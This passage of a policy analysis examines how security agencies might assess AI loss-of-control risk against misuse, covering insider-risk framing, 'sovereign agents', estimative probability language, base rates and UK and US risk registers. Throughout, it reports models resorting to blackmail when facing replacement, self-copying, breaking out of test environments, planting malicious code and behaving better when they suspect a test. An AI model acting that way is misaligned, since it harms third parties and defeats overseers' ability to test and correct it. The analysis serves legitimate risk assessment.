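Security institutions already have one category of threat that doesn't require malice, the insider threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes extending this category to AI. An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation's information, buildings, networks or staff. Since 2012, US policy has defined the insider threat as the danger that an insider will use this access to harm national security "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition therefore covers a clerk who accidentally loses a secret file as well as a spy who sells one.

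The memorandum reduces the definition to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, and argues that AI models now meet both. The US defence department has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves. They also make mistakes that could expose secrets, as a careless employee might. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in contrived tests doesn't prove that a model will misbehave in real use.

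They conclude that the risk from these models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. Existing programmes still mostly don't cover it, because many of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". On this account, the gap comes largely from how the rules are worded, and an official could start to close it by changing a definition instead of adding a new category of threat.

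The comparison between AI systems and human insiders holds well for access. It is much weaker for human behaviour, because insider-risk programmes rely on assumptions about why employees betray their employers and what might stop them, and some of these assumptions apply to software better than others.

- **Motive.** Investigators look for debts, grievances, foreign contacts and divided loyalties. A model has none of these in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalents are the goals it acquired in training and the instructions it receives, and investigators would need different skills to examine them.
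- **Vetting.** Officials judge applicants for a security clearance by common guidelines, largely on their past conduct, and then keep checking them. A new version of a model has little past conduct to examine. On the other hand, testers can put it through the same situation thousands of times, which they could never do with a human applicant. The memorandum recommends such tests in conditions that resemble the model's actual job.
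- **Deterrence.** Employees know that they could lose their careers or go to prison. Officials can revoke a model's access, but this only contains the damage, and there is little reason to think that the prospect would deter it. It might even do the opposite. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, some older models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

Unlike a human traitor, who works in one office at a time, a single model may also serve thousands of offices at once. Copies of a model share the same faults, so any fault missed in vetting is present in every office that uses the model.

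Besides vetting, Pistillo and colleagues want continuous monitoring that can promptly block a harmful action, and further controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both the tests and the monitoring. These measures are the most convincing part of the proposal because they don't depend on motive.

However, the insider approach covers only part of the loss-of-control problem, because it suits models that work inside government agencies and their contractors. OpenAI's agents had no authorised access to Hugging Face when they broke into it, so they were outsiders from the victim's perspective. Insider-risk rules might have applied within OpenAI, but a government programme for cleared staff would not have covered a private company's test environment.

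### Treating an uncontrolled agent as a new kind of actor

*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in autumn 2026, deals with systems that answer to no organisation. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises the next big risk as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

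In the CNAS report, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers define "persistent" and "sovereign" agents, which both operate outside human control but differ in their goals. A persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could complete, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. This account of their definitions comes from *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post and so a weak source for the details.

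Some months earlier, an academic paper, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined a version of the idea in which AI systems could pay for and extend their own operation. Its definition is economic, so an accountant could in principle check whether a system meets it.

The CNAS definition appeals to threat analysts because it describes an agent that seeks to survive, and that goal is something like the missing intent. The goal is also familiar, since analysts have long experience of governments and armed groups that put their own survival first. Such actors need resources and resist removal whatever else they want. Analysts could therefore predict some of a sovereign agent's behaviour even if they knew nothing about its origin.

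Nobody has yet documented a sovereign agent. *On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the agents in the Hugging Face break-in as rogue but not truly sovereign. Their model's weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have cut the power as a last resort, and the agents took no steps to survive a shutdown. Hermes also classes the agents as persistent. The CNAS researchers write that if sovereign agents "are not already possible, they will be soon", which is a forecast about capability. An intelligence agency that adopted the category now would be listing an actor that may not exist, although the Annual Threat Assessment already does much the same with code-breaking quantum computers.

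The practical recommendations depend less on the forecast. According to Hermes, the report recommends that AI companies name and evaluate sovereign agents in their safety frameworks, and that Congress make people who release one liable for the harm. It also proposes a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers that formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm. That precedent is useful because the group organised a defence against self-spreading software without waiting for anyone to establish who wrote it or why.

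### Does "intent" misdescribe a software failure?

Critics object to attributing human motives to software. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* notes that philosophers have long seen the ability to act intentionally as a difference between people and machines. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues.

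Officials who picture an enemy may turn to deterrence and retaliation when they need better engineering. Picturing an enemy can also excuse the people responsible. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology policy site, argued after the summer's break-ins that the agents had done just what people asked of them, which was to reach a goal by any means. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took a similar view of the federal hacking law. It ruled that a person, not the AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer, though it can be hard to work out which person.

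Defenders of the borrowed term can agree with all of this about blame but not about prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from the 1970s that it makes sense to credit a chess computer with beliefs and aims if doing so helps a player foresee its moves, whether or not the computer is conscious. An engineer who expects a fault like a jammed valve, which stays jammed until someone repairs it, will be unprepared for a system that pursues a goal and may look for a way around the repair.

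Researchers have also begun to treat the question as one of measurement. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring and controlling the agency of AI systems as a property separate from their intelligence. If such measurements prove reliable, a regulator could limit a system's agency without determining its intent. They would also address the critics' main worry, because a test score is harder to embellish than an account of a machine's hostile motives.

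The critics are still right to object to the word "intent", because it implies guilt and malice. "Propensity" would serve the same purpose in the formula without implying either.

The definition of a threat doesn't help with gradual, passive loss of control, in which no single system pursues anything harmful. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, points out that each decision to hand a task to an agent can be rational even when the decisions together leave people with formal authority but little real control. Liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, so it is hard to apply when the cause lies in thousands of interactions, and threat analysis has much the same problem.

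A model based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, may suit this case better. Benjamin Boudreaux describes one in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The researchers looked at how many humans and how many AI systems belong to the coalitions able to settle a decision, and how those numbers change over time. The model can track a loss of human agency without identifying a culprit, but applying it to a real government would require data that few collect.

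### Misuse analysis often assumes intent too

The comparison so far has made the case for misuse look stronger than it often is, because the group in the example had already revealed what it wanted. Much writing about AI misuse doesn't identify such a group. It shows that a model can do something dangerous and assumes that somebody will want to use it that way.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts a well-known example in which a model generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents in six hours. The demonstration is alarming, but it is evidence only of capability, because it doesn't identify anyone who wants such a weapon and could make one. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, is more open about its method. It begins with how AI is changing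 the technical environment instead of with particular threats, and argues that AI could invalidate assumptions behind today's US defences.

Cyber misuse has better evidence. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the Chinese espionage operation that used Claude, which had a known actor and purpose. For future operations, though, it has to infer intent from the incentives that states will face. This is normal practice, and it resembles what Singer described in 1958, when he argued that governments tend to read hostile intent into a rival's weapons.

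The assumption has a good defence. Among billions of people, some will want to do great harm, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An analyst can be confident that such intent exists without being able to name the next group. AI systems have no comparable record of causing mass deaths in pursuit of their own goals, which is a legitimate reason to score misuse higher.

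But the defence changes the question from what a particular actor intends to how often harmful intent occurs in a large population. Analysts could ask the same question about AI systems, since millions of agents are in use and a growing number of tests show how some of them misbehave. They might still rank misuse far above loss of control, but the ranking would then rest on estimates of how often each danger arises, and they would have very few past cases from which to estimate loss of control.

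## How analysts judge likelihood when there are no past cases

Intelligence analysts often estimate the likelihood of future events, such as a coup or an invasion, and US analysts follow written rules on how to word these estimates. They can also learn from many earlier coups and invasions. Severe loss of control has no past cases, and private companies hold much of the evidence that analysts might use instead.

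### From Kent's essay to Directive 203

The rules go back to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer describing reconnaissance photographs of a new airfield. The officer says the longest runway is 10,000 feet, which anyone with the photographs can check. The officer then says the airfield is "almost certainly" military, which is a judgement about something that somebody else knows. The officer also says the owners could easily lengthen the runways, but nobody can know whether they will if they haven't yet decided.

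Questions about loss of control involve two kinds of unknown. One is information that a laboratory's staff may already have, such as how their unreleased model behaves. The other is information that nobody can have yet, such as how a model that hasn't been built will behave.

Kent wanted analysts to choose their words more carefully. In March 1951 his office described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Kent took this to mean a chance of about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent tried to tie such words to numbers, but the CIA's introduction to his essay concedes that the attempt failed. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that intelligence readers broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other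 terms.

For decades, intelligence agencies resisted using numbers to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) quote a memorandum from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which "does not condone the use of probability percentages" in its products. They describe common worries that numbers make a guess look scientific and that many people reason badly with them.

According to research from the National Intelligence University, Congress took up the problem of how analysts express uncertainty after the attacks of September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, which contained unexplained statements of confidence. A 2004 law required reviews of how well intelligence products express uncertainty. The current rules, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), require analysts who state a likelihood to use one of seven terms or its listed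 equivalent.

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Security practitioners gave a median estimate of 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years. Analysts using this vocabulary would call that "unlikely", which many ministers would probably take to mean well below one chance in three. The scale also stops at 1%, so analysts have no standard word for odds of 1 in 10,000. That hardly matters for an election result, but 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are very different odds for an event that could kill millions of people.

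Analysts may also state their confidence, which describes how good their evidence and reasoning are. Confidence differs from likelihood, since someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The Directive therefore forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to describe their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, and to separate evidence from assumptions. They must weigh alternative explanations, particularly when an unlikely event could do great harm, and may not avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong.

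### Two sample judgements

The two judgements below are invented, but they follow the Directive's rules and draw on public evidence. One on misuse might read:

> State-sponsored and criminal groups will almost certainly use commercial AI models to break into American networks during the next 12 months. Confidence in this judgement is high. AI companies have disclosed many such operations since September 2025, and government tests show that models' hacking skills are improving quickly. But the companies see only their own customers' activity and have a commercial interest in how the cases look. The main assumption is that attackers will keep their access to capable models. If companies cut off that access, attackers would probably switch to models whose weights are public.

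One on loss of control might read:

> An AI system is very unlikely to cause more than $1 billion in damage during the next 12 months while its operators try and fail to stop it. Confidence in this judgement is low. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, but staff halted them. Government testers often catch models cheating. In no public case has a system defeated a determined effort to shut it down. The main assumption is that unreleased models behave much like those outsiders have tested. If they behave worse, the likelihood could be much higher.

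The evidence behind the misuse judgement shows capabilities growing steadily, so analysts who expect the trend to continue need little theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that pace.

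The least supported part of the loss-of-control judgement is the phrase "very unlikely". The same evidence would support "almost no chance" or "unlikely", and the analyst has no series of past cases to help choose between them. The evidence also concerns smaller events than loss of control. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, which shows that models pursue goals by unauthorised means. This finding provides little evidence about whether a model could keep going while people tried to stop it.

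The assumption about unreleased models is also weak. An analyst can check the main assumption in the misuse judgement by finding out which models attackers use, but would need access to the laboratories to check the one about unreleased models.

Still, the comparison makes misuse look easier to judge than it is, because another network intrusion is a far more ordinary event than a billion-dollar loss of control. An analyst judging the chance that terrorists will use AI to start an epidemic in the next 12 months would also have to extrapolate from lesser events, but could at least draw on the history of groups that tried to make biological weapons without AI.

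### How low confidence turns into low likelihood

Low confidence means that the estimate could be wrong in either direction, but *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, an academic article, notes that people sometimes confuse it with low probability.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows how the confusion arises even among people who know the rules. In spring 2011, analysts debated whether he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that estimates ranged from as low as 30 or 40% up to 95%, and that President Barack Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. By most accounts, he concluded that the odds were about even. The disagreement had in effect lowered the estimate, since the analysts who had worked on the case longest had put the odds higher.

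Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue that "confidence" covers three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how far new information could change the estimate. They tested the distinction in survey experiments. For the first experiment, described in *Analytic confidence and political decision making*, they recruited national security officials through the National War College. Each of the three had its own effect on how the officials evaluated decisions. The results show that statements about confidence influence what officials would do. They are weaker evidence that officials mistake low confidence for low likelihood, which the experiments were not designed to measure.

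For loss of control, the three parts of confidence have different practical consequences, which a minister can't learn from a rating of "low confidence" alone. The evidence is patchy, so governments need better sources. Experts' estimates differ enormously, so planning around a single figure is risky. Because developers release new models every few months, new information could quickly change the estimate, so governments have good reason to revisit it soon.

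Uncertainty can raise the probability that a decision-maker should use. Suppose three analysts, each equally likely to be right, put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The middle estimate is 2%, but the right figure for calculating expected losses is the average, 10.7%. This effect is common with rare events because an estimate near zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The average depends mostly on the highest estimate, so an agency that used it would have to check carefully whether the analyst who said 30% deserved equal weight.

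Low confidence can also affect how analysts describe a risk. An analyst who can't defend a probability term such as "likely" or "unlikely" may write only that something "could" happen, or leave likelihood out, as the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment did for loss of control.

### Estimating a rate from zero cases

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Analysts usually start from it and then adjust for what is different about the current case. A base rate of zero is hard to use, because a few years without an event don't show that it is impossible.

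The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the probability that it occurs in the next trial at

*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, have been in wide public use for about four years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. None has caused a loss-of-control catastrophe, so *s* is 0 and *n* is 4. The probability of one in the next year is 1/6, or about 17%.

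Analysts can also ask how high the yearly rate of catastrophe could be before several years without one would be surprising. If the rate is *p*, the chance of four years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 53% for *p*, so four years without a catastrophe are still consistent with a high yearly rate.

The results are very different if the count starts in 1956, when the field of artificial intelligence got its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

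| Start of the count | Quiet years | Laplace's rule, next year | 95% upper bound, yearly rate | Laplace's rule, next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, 2022 | 4 | 1/6 (17%) | 53% | 67% |
| AI research, 1956 | 70 | 1/72 (1.4%) | 4% | 12% |

In the Directive's vocabulary, a catastrophe next year is "very unlikely" on the first count and has "almost no chance" on the second. Over ten years, it is "likely" on the first count and "very unlikely" on the second. The danger is the same in both counts, and the estimates differ only because of the reference class, which is the set of past cases the analyst chooses to count.

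Neither class is a good basis for an estimate. For most of the period since 1956, AI programs were not capable of evading an operator, so those decades are weak evidence of safety. The four-year class is more relevant but so short that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption in Laplace's rule, which is that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. That assumption implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, which few people would have accepted in 2022. The rule also treats the rate as constant, although models are becoming more capable and companies are giving them more access.

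The 17% reflects how little analysts can infer from four years of data, and is not a forecast. The same rule gives 17% for catastrophic misuse such as an AI-assisted biological attack that causes mass deaths, because none has happened in those four years either. An analyst who considers such an attack more likely must be relying on other evidence.

Analysts can also count near misses, as aviation investigators do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This 21% rate is based on actual events, but it applies only to test runs of one model with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on.

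To estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe from such runs, an analyst would need to know how often they occur in ordinary use and how often one grows into something people can't stop. The second number is harder to estimate. Even if investigators had studied ten serious incidents and operators had regained control in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the chance that operators would fail to do so in the next one would be about 26%.

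### Why a good forecasting record may not carry over

Intelligence analysts can be very good at estimating likelihoods. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts rated the likelihood of each forecast event from 0 to 10 in internal drafts, and outside experts later determined what had happened.

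The forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They were also well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts rated, say, 75% likely happened about 75% of the time. When the forecasts erred, they were usually too cautious, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

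Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with vague wording such as "might" and those with unclear outcomes, but the results held up well when they added these forecasts back. Their 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found similar skill in 2,013 forecasts and no support for the idea that easy topics explained that skill.

These results are a good reason to trust an analyst's forecast of next year's election in a familiar country, but they are much less relevant to loss of control because the Canadian analysts were not forecasting rare events. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that the predicted outcomes happened in either about 40% or about 60% of cases. The forecasts looked up to roughly a year ahead, so the analysts could also see how earlier ones had turned out.

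The analysts' scale also had no values between 0 and 1 in 10, so the study can't show whether they could tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. Testing that would take many forecasts of rare events, because even if 100 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened. Researchers would have at most a handful of forecasts about loss of control, and a severe case would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to check them.

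Mandel and Barnes tested a correction that shows the danger of applying lessons from ordinary political forecasts to unprecedented events. The analysts were too cautious, so moving their forecasts towards the extremes made them more accurate on average. The correction turned a forecast of 9 in 10 into a certainty and a forecast of 1 in 10 into zero. Applied to an unprecedented disaster, it would turn a 10% chance into no chance at all. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

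### Evidence inside private companies

An agency without past cases can still look for direct evidence, as it would with a foreign weapons programme. For loss of control, the best evidence is in the training records, internal test results and incident logs of a few companies, and many of the most important companies are American. US intelligence agencies exist mainly to collect information about foreigners and can't spy on a laboratory in San Francisco as they would on a missile factory in North Korea, so they depend largely on what companies publish or choose to share.

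Outside reviewers face similar limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An analyst who followed Directive 203 would still have to tell readers about the veto right and the narrow access. Anthropic has since set out plans to give independent evaluators more information.

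Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that evaluators need deep, lasting access inside AI companies so they can verify, for instance, that a model never tried to undermine its developers during internal use. Outside tests can't establish this because the evidence is in the company's logs. Apollo would benefit from such access because it sells monitoring tools and works as an evaluator, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

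The knowledge gap is smaller for misuse because the companies aren't the only ones with valuable evidence. Victims report intrusions, police seize computers, and intelligence agencies intercept foreign hackers' communications.

### Models that suspect a test

Access to a model doesn't guarantee good evidence either, because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

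A model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% doesn't measure how misleading the result was. Early evidence suggests that the effect on behaviour can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

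In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An analyst can't correct for the effect of test awareness without knowing its size and direction.

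In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a dangerous tendency. A test catches 90 of them and passes all the safe ones, so 10 of the 910 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1%. If the dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 20, then 80 of the 980 models that pass are dangerous, or about 8%. That is only slightly below the original 10%, although every model that passes has the same clean result in both cases.

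The problem has already caused a disagreement about real models. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers repeated the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An analyst would have to present both explanations, which lead to very different forecasts.

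A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour look harmless. During the original exercise, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code through real people who were not involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model claims to be in a simulation.

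Directive 203 requires analysts to consider deception when they describe a source. They usually compare a suspect source with independent ones, such as satellite images or a second informant. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a record of its behaviour in ordinary use, which again belongs to the companies.

### Should thin evidence keep a risk low on the list?

Sceptics have a sensible argument for ranking loss of control near the bottom until the evidence improves. Agencies have a limited number of analysts, and there is thin evidence for almost any imaginable disaster. If thin evidence were enough to raise a danger's ranking, agencies would move staff from documented problems such as ransomware to whichever speculative danger had the most persuasive advocates.

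Some of the existing evidence is also reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. Sceptics can add that people now use AI agents on an enormous scale, and that each month without a catastrophe should slightly lower the estimated likelihood of one.

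But missing evidence counts against a danger only if someone has looked where the evidence would be. An agency with no access to the laboratories mostly hasn't looked, while testers have, with mixed results. In a later round of sabotage tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that models might have recognised them. The evhub essay also explains why its author remains very worried about future models, which are the main subject of a ten-year forecast.

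The sceptics' rule can also perpetuate itself. Agencies assign collectors and technical specialists to the subjects at the top of their lists, so a danger ranked low for lack of evidence tends to stay short of evidence. Unlike with most imagined disasters, much of the missing information about loss of control already exists, and someone could collect it.

The sceptics have good reason to resist a high probability that nobody can support, but they are less convincing when they treat the lack of support as a reason to stop investigating. An agency could keep "very unlikely" and "low confidence" in its assessment and still assign a small technical team to the question, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a reconnaissance satellite.

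## How time horizons and risk matrices rank the two risks

To rank misuse against loss of control, officials must do more than estimate how likely each is. They must also decide how many years ahead to look, how severe a version of each event to assess, and how to weigh a fairly common harm against a rare disaster. American and British officials made these choices differently, mostly before AI was a serious concern. The choices can move loss of control far up or down a list even when the evidence stays the same.

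### Two lists with different horizons

The Annual Threat Assessment doesn't score threats. U.S. Intelligence Community analysts describe threats to the homeland first. They focus on the coming year but include dangers for which "a near-term focus may help head off greater threats in the future", so the one-year focus doesn't rule out loss of control. Order and length are the only signs of rank, so a reader can't tell whether the analysts placed a danger low because they think it unlikely, distant or mild.

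The British method is much more explicit. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and covers 89 of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario happens at least once within two years for malicious risks and five years for others. Officials convert the results into scores.

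| Score | Likelihood in the window | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials score seven kinds of impact, including deaths, cost, disruption to essential services and damage to foreign relations, and combine them into one number. They then plot the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. A pandemic, for example, has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

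The UK government scores all risks on one scale so that readers can compare them, but the comparison is uneven because it assesses malicious risks over two years and non-malicious risks over five. An event with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five, so it scores 3 if it is malicious and 4 if it is an accident. The longer window would raise the assessed likelihood of loss of control if officials entered it as a non-malicious risk.

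### Where Britain puts AI

The matrix in the UK's risk register has no entry for AI, so it has not yet ranked either risk. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government lists AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, national security or people's way of life. That category suits the slow handover of decisions to machines, but not a model that breaks into hospital networks and resists removal, which would be an acute emergency by the government's own definition. The government acknowledges that AI has both chronic and acute implications, but its two examples are misinformation and lost competitiveness.

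UK officials took chronic risks out of the register after the 2020 edition and later developed a separate method for them. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025) covers 26 such risks. It gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that probabilistic assessments work less well for systemic, enduring risks. It draws on published research, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk feeds another. It also advises readers to think through scenarios from one year to more than 20 years ahead.

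A long time horizon evidently doesn't ensure that a risk assessment covers loss of control. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has such a horizon, but its AI chapter doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control. The chapter covers biased outputs, job losses, energy use, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with designing bioweapons. Its closest reference to loss of control is a remark that AI could advance faster than safety measures. Its longer-term uncertainties are about employment and an arms race that could make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

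The register can cover AI misuse under existing entries. A cyberattack on a hospital is already on the matrix whatever tools the attackers use, and officials can raise its score if AI makes it easier. The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026. Defence Online (2026) reported that it added seven risks while AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and widespread. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the additions include attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, each with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. None of the new scenarios the magazine lists involves an AI system acting on its own.

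Preparing for one addition, a mass digital outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024, would still be useful against loss of control. Infosecurity Magazine gives the likelihood of such an outage as anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. Hospitals, border posts and banks that are prepared for one are also better prepared for an AI system that takes down the same services, though an AI system, unlike an ordinary outage, could also work against the people restoring them.

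Before the 2026 edition came out, a member of Parliament asked whether it would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. Some British officials therefore assess the danger, but on a list that contains only AI risks, so a minister can use it to compare loss of control with AI-enabled fraud but not with floods or pandemics.

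Officials have looked further ahead in other work. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop, which Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* summarises as running from a "slow burn" to a take-off. Such scenarios help test whether a policy would still work if AI developed unexpectedly, but they aren't meant to show which risk should get additional funding.

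The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the new register, again puts AI among longer-term challenges. It mentions jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes. The government's tone had changed by September, when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that over the summer AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended", and that the ability to control such systems must advance along with their capabilities. Officials can now revise the classified assessment at any time, so they could add an entry without waiting for a new edition. In October the Cabinet Office announced protective measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

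The missing entry has practical effects because others use the register to plan. In England alone, 38 local resilience forums bring together the emergency services and other responders to prepare for risks in their areas. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, an article from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, encourages companies to use national registers when they review their own risks.

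### An American threshold based on damage

US officials preparing the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment first decided how much damage makes an event nationally significant. Stix and colleagues report that the threshold was $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. According to the Department of Homeland Security's public summary, officials considered only events with a distinct beginning and end, which excluded chronic social problems and long-term trends.

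An event can pass this kind of test without an adversary or a high probability, so loss of control can pass it more easily than it can make a list of the coming year's threats. Passive loss of control would still fail because it has no distinct beginning.

Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion, as the upper limit of "deviation", their mildest degree. They deliberately chose the highest of the official thresholds. As a result, $500 million of damage to a power grid by an AI agent would be nationally significant under the infrastructure threshold but only a deviation under theirs.

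A threshold also does not rank the events it selects for assessment. Officials still have to compare a $2 billion event that might happen next year with a $2 trillion event that might never happen.

### How the horizon changes the odds

The security practitioners' median estimate of a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years can look large or tiny depending on the window. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability *p* satisfies

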